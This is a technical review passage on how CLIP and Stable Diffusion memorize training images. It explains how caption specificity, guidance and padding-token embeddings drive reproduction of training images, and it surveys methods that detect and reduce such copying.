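None of these studies counted the titles of artworks, for which frequency has a different effect. A thousand captions that mention a spider come with many different pictures of the animal, so more examples teach the model a general concept. Captions that name Klimt's portrait come mostly with copies of one picture, all sharing the same composition, so more examples strengthen the link between the phrase and that image.

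### Evidence that CLIP memorizes particular pairs

CLIP can also retain details of a pair that isn't famous. Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, tested this with captions that leave out some of the objects in their images. They trained two CLIP models on separate sets of pairs. They then used each model to find the images in a separate public collection that best matched a caption from the first model's training set. An object detector listed the objects in these matches.

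Both models should find images of what the caption mentions and the things that usually accompany it. If the first model's matches also contain more of the unmentioned objects from the original photograph than the second model's do, the first model has probably retained those objects from training.

With 10 million training pairs, the first model's matches were more accurate than the second's for some captions and less accurate for others, but the share on which it did better was 9.1 percentage points larger. Without memorization, the two shares would have been about equal. The gap shrank as the training set grew from one million to 50 million pairs, but a few pairs remained strongly memorized.

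Hiding a random 30% of each caption's tokens during training cut the 9.1-point difference to 3.4 points and lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 25.2% to 24.1%. Much of the memorization therefore seems to depend on the same wording being repeated in training.

These models went through their data 200 times, compared with 32 for OpenAI's CLIP, so they had more opportunity to memorize. Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues later developed a way to test released models for memorization without retraining. They found that openly released models typically memorize less overall than similar models trained on part of the same data.

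Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, studied which pairs CLIP memorizes most. They first defined how well a model aligns an image with its caption:

alignment = similarity of the image and its caption
 − average similarity of the image and unrelated captions
 − average similarity of the caption and unrelated images

Their memorization score is the alignment in a model trained with the pair minus the alignment in a model trained without it. A high alignment alone wouldn't show memorization, since any good CLIP model will match a photograph of a dog with the words "a dog". To save computation, they left out thousands of pairs at once rather than training a new model for each pair.

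The team trained these models on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions. They shuffled the captions of 500 of the 5,000 image-caption pairs used to train only one of the two models, so that these captions no longer matched their images. The shuffled pairs had an average memorization score of 0.586, compared with 0.440 for the others. A separate measure of memorization, which applies to one encoder at a time, was higher for the text encoder (0.209) than for the image encoder (0.168). Using five captions per image instead of one slightly reduced the average memorization score, from 0.438 to 0.423.

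A model can't use what it learned from other images to connect a shuffled caption to its image, so it has to learn that pair individually. The same is true of many titles, such as Klimt's. This suggests that captions with little more than a title encourage memorization, although Wang and colleagues tested false captions rather than correct ones like titles.

*MultiMem* (Wang, Boenisch and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to models that also handle sound and video. Mismatched meaning again influenced memorization most, and text contributed more than any other kind of data.

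The déjà vu test and the score in *Captured by Captions* work poorly for famous works, because both compare a model trained on a pair with one that wasn't. If copies of Klimt's portrait remain in both training sets, both models will learn its title, and the difference between them will be close to zero. A low average score is therefore weak evidence about the pictures that occur most often.

### Why CLIP can't draw the picture

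CLIP can learn that a title belongs to a painting, but it can't produce the painting because it has no decoder to turn an embedding back into an image. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) gives the lack of a decoder as one reason memorization in such models is hard to measure. It is also why Jayaraman and colleagues had to search a collection of existing images. CLIP can find Klimt's portrait only in a collection that contains it.

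The training task doesn't require an embedding to hold a complete picture, either. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) relates CLIP's loss to mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another:

information shared by the image and text embeddings ≥ log N − loss

For a batch of 32,768 pairs, even a loss of zero guarantees only 15 bits of shared information between the text and image embeddings, just enough to pick out one image from the batch. By comparison, the smallest image files that LAION kept were 5 kilobytes, or about 40,000 bits. The embeddings may share more than this minimum. CLIP has to distinguish each image from a different set of images in every pass, but it can do so without recording where each gold shape lies on the dress.

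To see what an encoder has retained, researchers need a second model to turn its embeddings into pictures. *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (2023), an earlier study of encoders trained on images without captions, used a separate generative model for this.

In Stable Diffusion, the denoiser produces the picture. The early versions take only the text encoder from CLIP, and the developers kept it fixed while they trained the denoiser on LAION's pairs. CLIP's image encoder isn't used when a user enters a prompt, so nothing it retained about Klimt's painting can reach the output.

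The denoiser has to learn its own link between the text embeddings and the image. Kim and No (2026) point out in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* that it also receives more than the one embedding per text that CLIP's training directly optimizes. If the text encoder gives the title of Klimt's painting embeddings unlike those of other captions, the denoiser can associate them with one composition. The colours and arrangement of shapes in that composition have to come from the denoiser's parameters.

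## Why a specific caption can call up one image

When noise completely hides a training image, the denoiser can use only the caption to predict the image underneath. The title of Klimt's portrait narrows the possibilities to one or two images, far fewer than "Sunset over the sea" does.

### The ideal prediction is an average

Let *x* be an image, *c* its caption and *z* the noised image, √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε. If ε̂ is the denoiser's prediction of the noise *ε*, the training loss is

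loss = average of ‖ε − ε̂(z, a, c)‖²

over all image-caption pairs, noise levels and draws of noise.

A prediction of the noise implies a prediction x̂ of the clean image, since one can put ε̂ into the formula for *z* and solve for *x*. At any given noise level, the two errors are proportional:

‖ε − ε̂‖² = a / (1 − a) · ‖x − x̂‖²

So the best prediction of the noise is also the best prediction of the image.

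Suppose that several training images have the caption *c*. Any of them could have turned into the same *z*, each with different noise. The noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve), so the probability that image *x*ᵢ turns into *z* is proportional to

wᵢ = exp(−‖z − √a · xᵢ‖² / (2(1 − a)))

This weight is high when the image, scaled by √a, lies close to *z*. The denoiser has to give a single answer for all the candidates, and its expected error is proportional to Σᵢ wᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̂‖². Setting the derivative with respect to x̂ to zero gives

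x̂ = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

The sums run over all training pairs with the caption *c*, so an image that occurs 1,000 times with that caption counts 1,000 times. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (Dodson, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives this weighted average for models without captions. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) point out in *Beyond Sample Copying* that adding a condition restricts the average to the images that satisfy it.

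At the start of generation, *z* is almost pure noise and *a* is close to 0. The term √a · xᵢ then vanishes, and every image has the same weight. The ideal prediction is the plain average of all the images with the caption, which makes the weights easy to work out:

| Training images with the caption | Weight in the average |
|---|---|
| 1,000 copies of a poster and 10 other images | poster: about 99% |
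| 1,000 different images | each image: 0.1% |
| 100,000 images, of which 1,000 are copies of a poster | poster: 1% |

The poster has 1,000 copies in both the first and the last case, but its weight falls from 99% to 1% because many other images share the general caption. The weight depends on caption specificity, or how narrowly the caption picks out one image. Repetition isn't necessary for a high weight, since a picture with a single copy has a weight of 100% if its caption occurs nowhere else.

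When a caption always appears with the same poster, the ideal prediction looks like that poster from the first denoising step, whereas a caption shared by 1,000 different pictures gives their average, which is a blur. This fits Webster's finding that prompts that reproduce training images often give a recognizable picture after one step.

As the noise decreases, the fit between *z* and each image has a larger effect on that image's weight. Suppose that in the last case the poster fits *z* better than the other images, so its exponent is higher by 10. The weight of each copy then grows by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, relative to the others, and the poster's total rises from 1% to more than 99%. A general caption can therefore still produce the poster, but only if the random noise happens to fit it better than the other images.

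Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, show that an ideal denoiser reproduces the training images, each as often as it occurs in the data. When the denoiser is given a caption, each image's weight in the table is therefore also the share of seeds that produce it. The poster would appear for about 99 seeds in 100 with the specific caption and for one in 100 with the general one.

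### Why real models usually generalize

An ideal denoiser would return a training image for every caption it was trained on, and even if 1,000 different images shared a caption, each output would be a copy of one of them. Real models mostly produce new pictures, so the formula can't be the whole explanation. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026), which compares mathematical formulas for denoising with trained networks, also reports that the ideal denoiser's outputs don't match the networks'.

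How close a network comes to the ideal depends on the amount of training data. Dodson and colleagues trained one network on 1,000 of the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and another of the same kind on 50,000. They counted an output as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. The network trained on 1,000 photographs copied in 92.2% of cases, and the one trained on 50,000 copied in none.

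Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues trace this to the order in which networks learn in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025). They trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale pictures of faces. The networks produced good new faces after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of pictures. Copies appeared later, after roughly 300 training steps per picture, so with ten times as many pictures, copying took ten times as many steps to appear.

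The proposed explanation is that when little noise is left, the ideal prediction changes abruptly between one training image and the next. Networks learn smooth functions first, and a smooth function also gives sensible predictions between the training images. If training stops early enough, the network never learns these abrupt changes. With enough training data, the network has too few parameters to represent the ideal prediction, so it doesn't memorize the images however long training lasts.

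A network large enough to store every training image doesn't have to memorize them, either. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that such a network can also represent a solution that generalizes, and compares the training losses of the two kinds of solution to work out when a network will memorize.

Copying depends mainly on medium noise levels. Dodson and colleagues swapped their two networks for part of the generation process. When the network trained on 50,000 images took over only at medium noise, the copying rate fell from 92.2% to zero, and the opposite swap raised it from zero to 92.2%. Swaps at high or low noise had almost no effect.

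Newer image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use a related method, rectified flow, which moves from noise to image along straight lines. In *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, Rao and Moyer (2026) found that it was easiest to tell whether an image was in a small model's training data from the predictions the model made halfway between noise and image.

Kaiser and Kollmann found that more specific conditions shift this effect towards higher noise. They sorted CIFAR-10 images into classes by visual similarity and trained models with different numbers of classes. With more classes, the models' advantage in denoising training images over unseen ones grew and shifted to noisier inputs. This agrees with the formula, because with fewer images in each class, a model needs less information from the noisy input to single one out. Kaiser and Kollmann regard text prompts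 as the extreme case of specific conditions.

### Conditions that belong to one image

Most web captions come close to the extreme where each caption belongs to only one image, since many of them occur only once. *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (Kim and Lee, 2026) analyses models in which every training image has its own condition. The ideal prediction for each condition is then its one image at every noise level, so the denoiser could ignore the noisy input. For a simplified network, the paper shows mathematically that the more a condition reveals about its image, the smaller the network that can memorize the image.

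They then trained ordinary denoisers on 32,768 small pictures of faces. Instead of a caption, each face came with a shrunken version of itself, at 8 × 8, 4 × 4 or 2 × 2 pixels. Models given the 8 × 8 version began to copy at smaller model sizes, while the largest model given the 2 × 2 version produced copies only 4.5% of the time. Copying also depended on using shrunken faces from the training set. With shrunken versions of new faces, fewer than 0.2% of outputs were copies in every setting except the largest model with the 2 × 2 version, where 1.9% were.

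Given a new 8 × 8 version, the model produced new faces that looked nearly the same for every seed. So agreement between seeds, which researchers use to detect copies, can also come from a very informative condition.

Even a label that doesn't describe an image can lead a model to copy it. Gu and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and none of its outputs were copies. When they gave each image its own label, such as a serial number, more than 65% of the outputs were copies. In another test, they assigned labels at random to 5,000 images. The share of copies rose from about 10% when all the images had the same label to more than 90% with 1,000 labels, or about five images per label. Ten random labels led to about as much copying as the ten true categories.

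Dividing the images into small groups was therefore enough to cause copying, which supports the idea that a title alone can call up a painting it doesn't describe. However, these labels weren't text, and the models learned an embedding for each one from scratch.

Gu and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, training the finished model further on small sets of images from Imagenette, a collection of photographs in ten categories. With 400 images, 22% of outputs were copies when every caption was "a picture", and 47% were copies when each caption was "a picture of" the image's category. With 2,000 images, both figures were below 1%. When they trained only a small set of added parameters, copying was much rarer and often absent.

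### Fixed, class, descriptive and random captions

In their 2023 experiments, Somepalli and colleagues tested captions more thoroughly. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on Imagenette with four kinds of caption:

- **Fixed:** "An image" for every picture.
- **Class:** "An image of" followed by the category.
- **Descriptive:** a description of each picture by BLIP, a captioning model.
- **Random:** a random sequence of six tokens for each picture.

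They trained each model for 100,000 steps with 16 images per step, then generated 4,000 images from captions used in training. For each output, they found the highest SSCD score against any training image, and they summarized each model by the 95th percentile of these scores.

All four models scored higher than Stable Diffusion did before fine-tuning. Descriptive captions led to the most copying and the fixed caption to the least. The formula predicts the result for the fixed caption, since an average over the whole dataset doesn't favour any particular image.

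The formula doesn't explain why descriptive captions led to more copying than random ones. A random sequence belongs to one picture, which gives that picture a weight of 100%. A description can't give a higher weight, and it gives a lower one if the captioner describes several pictures in the same words. The difference must come from how easily the network learns to pair each kind of caption with its picture.

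Somepalli and colleagues conclude that a caption must be related to its picture to be most useful for retrieving it. This is probably because Stable Diffusion could already draw what a description mentions, so fine-tuning only had to add the details of a particular picture. A random sequence used as a caption did not describe anything the model could already draw.

Somepalli and colleagues had kept the text encoder fixed, which probably also made random captions harder to learn, because the encoder could not adjust its embeddings to help the denoiser tell the random sequences apart. When they trained the encoder too, copying increased with all four kinds of caption, especially descriptive and random ones.

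The overall quality of the images supports the same conclusion. FID, which measures how far a set of generated images is from the training set as a whole (lower is better), was 17.7 with descriptive captions. It was 39.8 with random captions, hardly better than the 40.6 with the fixed caption. This evidence is weaker because copying itself lowers FID.

Gu and colleagues' results are compatible with this account. They trained their models from scratch, so true categories had no initial advantage over random labels, and the models could learn whatever label embeddings worked best.

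The title of a famous painting is probably easier to learn than a random sequence, because CLIP's training has already linked the title with the picture.

### Repeating an image with one caption or with 20

Somepalli and colleagues then tested repetition. They made some images more likely to come up in training, either always with the same caption or with 20 captions written by BLIP. The table shows the scores for 10,000 images from LAION when the repeated images came up five times as often as the others:

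| Training data | SSCD score exceeded by the top 5% of outputs |
|---|---|
| No repeated images | 0.638 |
| Repeated images, same caption each time | 0.663 |
| Repeated images, varied captions | 0.576 |

Repeating images with the same caption increased copying, but repeating them with varied captions reduced it below the level seen without repetition. As repetition increased further, the copying score kept falling with varied captions. With the same caption it generally rose, though for the LAION images it fell again when the repeated images appeared more than ten times as often. Longer training increased copying in every case, but more slowly when the captions varied.

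Somepalli and colleagues argue that if a specific caption is like a key, an image with many keys is harder to memorize. This doesn't follow from the formula alone, because if each of the poster's 20 captions is used for no other image, the poster has a weight of 100% under all of them.

The reduction may occur partly because the network sees each pairing less often. An image that comes up five times as often but has 20 captions appears with each caption a quarter as often as an unrepeated image appears with its single caption. Another possible reason is that BLIP's descriptions are probably less specific than many web captions. A title may belong to one poster, while "a man standing next to a car" fits many pictures, and a network that treats similar captions alike will average over those pictures.

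Neither reason explains why repeating images more often with varied captions lowered the score further, since each image-caption pair then appeared more often. The further drop may come from the images with only one caption, which were easier to memorize. The number of training steps was fixed, so each extra appearance of a repeated image left fewer appearances for these images. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

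Multiple captions for an image also have to differ enough to work as separate captions. On Imagenette, BLIP's captions for a picture could be very similar, and Somepalli and colleagues suggest that they then worked almost like one repeated caption.

CLIP shows a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues found that varying the captions during its training reduced memorization more than varying the images did.

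### Repeated images in LAION

Somepalli and colleagues looked for repeated images in their eight million consecutive entries from LAION-2B to see whether the pattern holds for a model trained on web data. They linked any two images with an SSCD score above 0.7 and treated each connected group as copies of one picture. They kept the groups with at least 250 images, which left about 50 groups and 45,000 images.

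For each pair of captions in a group, the researchers multiplied the similarity of the CLIP embeddings by the proportion of words the captions shared. For example, "Sewing the Sail painting" and "Sewing the Sail art print" share three of their six distinct words, so the proportion is 0.5. The researchers used the median of these products over all pairs to measure how alike the group's captions were. They then used 40 captions from each group as prompts.

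Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced the repeated images in some groups, but only where the captions were also similar. An image could have hundreds of copies in the training data and still not appear when the model was given its captions. This real-world result parallels the fine-tuning result and shows that the number of copies of an image is a poor predictor of whether a prompt will reproduce it.

The sample is small, however, and some of its groups are weak evidence about artworks. A few consisted of placeholder images that websites show when a picture is missing, and others of similar-looking charts. A placeholder's captions describe whatever picture is missing, so they have little in common, and the model has seen many other images with captions like them. Such groups would make varied captions seem to protect against reproduction more than they do for a painting whose captions all contain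 its title.

The comparison also can't show what would happen if the same image had different captions. Stable Diffusion 2.1 was trained after its developers had removed many duplicates. It copied far fewer of these groups, and those it still copied had similar captions. It also copied other images, so removing duplicates didn't solve the problem.

### What fine-tuning leaves uncertain

Most of the controlled evidence on captions comes from fine-tuning. Somepalli and colleagues defend the use of fine-tuning by noting that Stable Diffusion's developers trained it in stages, ending with smaller, selected collections. They also checked that the model scored much lower for copying the same images before fine-tuning, so it had learned to copy them during the experiment.

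But the conditions encouraged memorization. Training ran for 100,000 steps, with 16 images per step, on a set of 10,000 images, so each image came up about 160 times even without deliberate repetition. In the original training on billions of pairs, an image with a single copy came up far less often. The experiments can therefore show which captions make copying more likely, but not how often a large model will copy an image that has a specific caption. The fine-tuned model had also already learned to match descriptions to images, which may exaggerate the advantage of descriptions over random captions.

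The summary score adds to the uncertainty because it doesn't show how many outputs are copies. In *SolidMark*, Kriplani, Pham and colleagues (2025) point out that copying can decrease among the top 4% of outputs without changing the score that the top 5% exceed. They recommend counting the outputs above several thresholds instead.

They also tested memorization by putting a grey border of random brightness around each of 5,000 LAION images, fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on them, and asking the model to add the border to an image without one. Changing the words of the caption hardly affected how many borders the model got right, although similar changes had reduced SSCD scores in experiments by Somepalli and colleagues. The caption may therefore matter more for retrieving an image from a prompt than for whether the model has stored it.

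Another fine-tuning experiment supports the idea that captions matter. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) tested a method that trains on noisy images to reduce memorization. When the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 10,000 LAION image-caption pairs, the method had little effect until they also changed how the model used text.

The closest test with real captions and a model trained from scratch used three-dimensional shapes. In *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had a model describe each shape in a phrase, a sentence and a paragraph, then trained a generator on each set of captions. Generators trained on more detailed captions produced shapes closer to the training shapes. In a separate comparison with the same prompts, a model trained on pictures of the objects memorized more than one trained on the shapes, so the effect may well be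 at least as strong for images.

An equivalent test for images would train several large generators from scratch on the same pictures, changing only the captions, and count how often each generator reproduced a training image. The caption comparison for DALL-E 3 trained models this way but didn't count copies.

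## How the prompt steers generation towards a stored image

A prompt can affect Stable Diffusion's output only through cross-attention, in which each region of the forming image draws information from the prompt's embeddings. At every denoising step, the software also amplifies the difference the prompt makes. Both processes look unusual when the prompt is strongly linked to one training image, and researchers can often detect this after a single step.

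### Cross-attention

Inside the denoiser, the forming image is a grid of vectors, one for each region. Cross-attention combines this grid, *h*, with the prompt's embeddings, *y*. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, give the standard formulas. The denoiser first multiplies *h* and *y* by matrices of numbers that it learned in training:

Q = hW₁  K = yW₂  V = yW₃

It then computes

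output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Each row of Q corresponds to a region of the image, and each row of K and V corresponds to a token of the prompt. The product QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of region and token. Dividing by √d, where *d* is the number of entries in a row of Q, keeps these scores in a moderate range. The softmax function turns each region's scores into weights that add up to 100%, and the region receives the weighted average of the rows of V.

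If a region's scores for three tokens are 4, 2 and 0, the weights are proportional to e⁴, e² and e⁰, or 54.6, 7.4 and 1. The tokens therefore get about 87%, 12% and 2% of the weight, and the region draws mostly on the first. With a prompt about dogs on grass, some regions would probably draw mostly on "dogs" and others on "grass".

### Classifier-free guidance

The amplification comes from a method called classifier-free guidance. During training, the software sometimes replaces the caption with an empty one, so the denoiser learns to predict noise both with and without a description. During generation, it makes both predictions at each step and combines them:

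guided prediction = ε̂(empty) + g · [ε̂(prompt) − ε̂(empty)]

The number *g* is the guidance strength. At 1, the result is simply the prediction for the prompt. Studies of copying usually use 7.5. If the prediction at one point of the grid is 0.10 with the empty prompt and 0.12 with the real one, the guided prediction is

0.10 + 7.5 × (0.12 − 0.10) = 0.25

Guidance has increased the prompt's effect from 0.02 to 0.15, putting the result far outside the range of the two original predictions. Users accept this exaggeration because images generated without guidance look much worse.

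### Early steps overshoot the training image

In *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2025) studied what guidance does when the prompt leads to a copy. They ran 436 of the prompts Webster collected through Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 50 seeds each, at guidance strengths of 1 and 7.5. They scored each output by averaging two SSCD scores, one for its similarity to the training image and one for the similarity of the 50 outputs to each other. Outputs that scored at least 0.75 counted as memorized.

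Their main result follows from the formulas. At the first step, the grid *z* is almost pure noise, so with an empty prompt the denoiser predicts that nearly everything in it is noise:

ε̂(empty) ≈ z

With a memorized prompt, the denoiser predicts the noise that would be left if the training image *x* lay underneath:

ε̂(prompt) ≈ z − s · x, where s = √a / √(1 − a)

The two predictions differ by −s · x, and guidance multiplies this difference by *g*. Converting the guided prediction of the noise into a prediction of the clean image then gives

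x̂ ≈ g · x

At a strength of 7.5, the first estimate is therefore roughly the training image with all its values multiplied by 7.5. Kim and colleagues call this overestimation. The conditional average in the previous section gives a slightly more exact version. With an empty prompt and pure noise, the ideal prediction is the average of all training images, μ, so the guided estimate is μ + g · (x − μ), which multiplies the training image's difference from the average by g.

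The measurements agree with this. Without guidance, the estimates for memorized prompts were closer to the training image than those for other prompts after one step, ten steps and all 50. With guidance, they were further away after the first step but pointed in almost the same direction, and guidance still led to more copying.

Overfitting (fitting particular training examples too closely) seems to create the link between prompt and image, and guidance strengthens that link's effect. If the prompt made no difference to the prediction, guidance would have nothing to amplify. Kim and colleagues conclude that overfitting cannot by itself explain memorization, because the error on the training image is larger when copying is strongest. But training doesn't use guidance, and without guidance the denoiser fit the memorized images unusually well.

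### How different seeds lead to the same picture

The overestimate matters because the software builds the next grid from it. If *a*′ is the value of *a* at the next step,

next grid = √a′ · x̂ + √(1 − a′) · guided prediction

If the estimate is several times too large, the next grid contains too much of the training image, whatever the seed. The prompt's embeddings stay the same during generation, so runs with different seeds differ only in their grids. As the grids take on more of the training image, the denoiser's predictions become more similar, which makes the next grids even more similar.

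To follow this process, Kim and colleagues estimated how much of the training image and how much of the starting noise each grid contained. If the denoiser always predicted the training image exactly, these amounts would be √a and √(1 − a). For memorized prompts, the amounts stayed close to these values without guidance, but with guidance the amount of training image grew much faster and the starting noise disappeared early. The results were similar with a sampling method that adds fresh noise at every step.

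The excess of the training image, added up over all steps, had a correlation of 0.92 with the copying score. This is partly expected, because the sum includes the last steps, when a grid that is turning into a copy must contain a lot of the training image. Stronger evidence is that after only ten of the 50 steps, the variation between grids from different seeds was already correlated with the final score (0.71). The best evidence is the comparison between runs with and without guidance, because the model and prompts stay the same and only that setting changes. This comparison also helps explain why switching guidance on later, a remedy that researchers have proposed, can prevent copies.

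### A large difference between prompt and no prompt

The difference between the two predictions is itself a sign of copying. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, noticed that an ordinary output stays partly tied to its starting noise, so that different prompts with the same seed often give similar layouts. With memorized prompts, the starting noise hardly matters. They reasoned that the prompt must be having an unusually strong effect, and measured it by the length of the vector

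ε̂(prompt) − ε̂(empty)

averaged over the denoising steps. The derivation by Kim and colleagues explains why this works. At the first step, the vector is approximately −s · x for a memorized prompt, while for an ordinary prompt it is close to zero.

Wen and colleagues tested the measure on 500 prompts from Webster's study and 2,000 others that they assumed were not memorized. After one step with one seed, a memorized prompt scored higher than an ordinary one 96% of the time. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary prompts, the measure detected 76% of the memorized ones and took 0.2 seconds. With four seeds and ten steps, it detected 98%. Comparing 16 finished images by SSCD took about 40 seconds and detected 52%.

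Scores were somewhat lower for copied templates, such as Webster's room with its changing carpet, because only part of the image is fixed.

These figures probably overstate how well the method would find unknown cases. Webster looked for prompts that give a recognizable picture after one denoising step, so the list favours prompts with a strong effect at the start of generation. A prompt that reproduces its image for one seed in 100 may not have this early effect. The same caution applies to most of the research on what happens inside the model, since nearly all of it uses Webster's list.

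### Which tokens receive the attention

Cross-attention weights show which tokens the effect comes from. Stable Diffusion always gives the denoiser 77 embeddings, which represent, in order, a start token, the words of the prompt, an end token, and padding that fills the remaining places. CLIP's text encoder works from left to right, so each embedding can reflect only its own token and the ones before it. The start token's embedding therefore contains nothing about the prompt, while those of the end token and padding can reflect all of it. *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the end token and padding "summary tokens".

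Ren and colleagues compared Webster's memorized prompts with 500 ordinary prompts written by ChatGPT. For the ordinary prompts, the start token received more than 80% of the attention on average at every step. Its share grew as the image took shape, apparently because the denoiser needs little more from the text once the main shapes are in place. For the memorized prompts, the start token received very little attention, and most of the attention went to a few words or summary tokens, which the researchers call trigger tokens.

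To measure how widely attention was spread, they used entropy:

E = −Σᵢ āᵢ log āᵢ

Here āᵢ is the average weight of token *i*, and *E* is low when a few tokens have most of the weight. In the earliest steps, entropy was lower for memorized prompts because ordinary prompts drew on a wider range of tokens. In later steps, it was higher for memorized prompts because attention for ordinary prompts had collected on the start token by then. Low entropy therefore isn't a reliable sign of copying, even though memorized prompts concentrate attention on a few informative tokens. The more consistent difference is that these tokens keep their influence until the end.

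The kind of copying also affects which tokens receive more attention. The model attended more to the summary tokens with prompts that reproduce a whole image, and more to the words with template prompts. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model has overfitted to words shared by a group of captions. For example, "Plattville Green Area Rug by Andover Mills" and "Anzell Blue/Gray Area Rug by Andover Mills" both end in "Area Rug by Andover Mills".

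At the first step, these patterns separated memorized from ordinary prompts best in the fourth and fifteenth of the denoiser's 16 cross-attention layers.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention*, looked at the last step instead. On a map of the image where brightness shows the attention weight on the end token, an ordinary output is nearly black apart from fine edges and scattered dots, while a copy has large bright areas. Chen and colleagues confirmed the difference in 9,600 images, 16 from each of 300 memorized and 300 ordinary prompts. Weights were close to zero for the ordinary prompts, higher for partial copies and highest for copies of a whole image.

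The bright areas also show which part of the picture the model has copied. This is useful for templates, which SSCD can miss, and it doesn't require access to the training images.

### Why the padding matters so much

The end token receives attention when the model generates a copy, but this doesn't prove that the token causes the copying. Kim and No tested the causes directly by changing some of the prompt's 77 embeddings and generating the image again. They used ten seeds for each of 458 prompts that consistently make Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce a near-copy of one training image. They measured the SSCD similarity between each new image and the one from the unchanged embeddings. "Masking" an embedding means replacing all its numbers with zeros.

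| Change to the embeddings | Similarity to the original output |
|---|---|
| Mask the end token only | 0.95 |
| Replace the padding with copies of the end token's embedding | 0.85 |
| Replace the words and end token with the average padding embedding | 0.50 |
| Replace the words and padding with the end token's embedding | 0.49 |
| Mask the words | 0.42 |
| Mask the padding | 0.07 |
| Mask the padding and end token, keeping only the words | 0.04 |

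Without the embeddings of its own words, a prompt still led to a broadly similar picture. With only those embeddings, the picture was lost.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 fills the unused places in a prompt by repeating the end token until there are 77 tokens. CLIP's training directly optimizes only the end token's embedding, which has to represent the whole text when CLIP compares it with images. The repeated tokens get almost the same embedding, so the denoiser receives many near-copies of a summary of the prompt. All the memorized prompts that Kim and No examined had fewer than 40 tokens. A prompt with 15 tokens leaves room for about 60 copies.

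Under the cross-attention formula, repeated summary tokens can together receive much more attention than a single one, even if each token's score stays the same. Suppose that the start token's score is 4 and each summary token's score is 0, and ignore the words. A single summary token gets a weight of 1 / (54.6 + 1), or about 2%. Sixty of them together get 60 / (54.6 + 60), or about 52%. Masking the end token alone made almost no difference because dozens of near-copies remained. Kim and No found that the padding next to the end token also receives unusually high attention when the model produces a copy of a training image.

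The word embeddings evidently contribute something, even if the summary matters more. All three changes that removed the words but kept the summary roughly halved the similarity, to between 0.42 and 0.50. The paper therefore goes a little too far in describing the influence of the word embeddings as minimal.

Masking is also a crude test, because masking 60 tokens may weaken the influence of the whole prompt, whatever those tokens contained. In the formula, a token whose embedding is zero has a score of 0, so the token still takes up some attention but passes on no information. Many of the images generated with only the word embeddings were badly degraded, not just different.

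Two other tests avoid this problem. In the first, Kim and No swapped both the padding and the end token's embedding between two prompts, and the model drew the other prompt's picture. Swapping only the end token's embedding had no visible effect. In the second, they padded memorized prompts with a neutral "!" token, which they propose as a remedy, and most of the copying disappeared.

### Why trigger words still matter

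These results seem to conflict with evidence that changing one or two words can prevent a copy. Wen and colleagues calculated how strongly each token affected the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions. In their examples, changing the two most influential tokens stopped the copying, while changing less influential ones did not.

Wen and colleagues changed the text before it was encoded, while Kim and No changed the embeddings afterwards. If a user changes "Klimt" to another name, the encoder computes new embeddings for every later token, including the end token and all the padding. Masking the embedding for "Klimt" after encoding leaves dozens of summary embeddings that still reflect the name, because the encoder has already included each word's effect in them.

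Their result may not hold for template prompts, because they tested only prompts that reproduce a whole image. According to Ren and colleagues, template prompts draw more attention to the words themselves.

### Why Stable Diffusion 2.1 behaves differently

Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses OpenCLIP, a different version of CLIP, as its text encoder. OpenCLIP pads prompts with a neutral token, so the padding embeddings are no longer near-copies of the end token's embedding. Kim and No argue that this change, which the developers probably didn't intend as a safeguard, is the main reason version 2.1 produces so few exact copies.

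Webster published 500 candidate prompts for each version:

| Kind of output | Version 1.4 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the image paired with the prompt | 86 | 4 |
| Copy of another training image | 30 | 0 |
| Copied template | 229 | 215 |
| No copying found | 155 | 281 |

These prompts aren't a random sample, so the numbers don't show how often either version copies. Among these prompts, copies of whole images became rare, but copied templates didn't.

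The padding explanation fits this pattern if whole-image copies depend on the summary and templates depend on shared words. The removal of duplicates from version 2.1's training data also fits, because it would reduce exact copies while many versions of a room with different carpets could remain. The test with "!" shows that repeated summaries help Stable Diffusion 1.4 retrieve images it has already memorized, but not that version 2.1 would have memorized those images with different padding. Separating the two causes would require training two models on the same data and changing only the padding.

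### Whether a few neurons store an image

Hintersdorf and colleagues tried to find where the denoiser stores a memorized image by searching the layers that compute V, the information that cross-attention passes from the prompt to the image. A neuron in these layers computes one number from each token's embedding.

The NeMo method first identifies neurons whose activity for a memorized prompt is far outside the range for ordinary prompts. It switches these off, adding more if necessary, until the first denoising steps from different seeds no longer resemble each other. It then switches neurons back on, first by layer and then one at a time, and keeps off only those needed to prevent the copying. Often only a few neurons had to stay off, and in many cases only one. With those neurons off, the prompt that had always produced the same image produced varied images.

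A single neuron can't hold a detailed photograph. Hintersdorf and colleagues write that these neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the denoiser carry it out. However, their abstract calls the neurons "responsible for memorizing particular training samples", which suggests that switching them off removes the image from the model.

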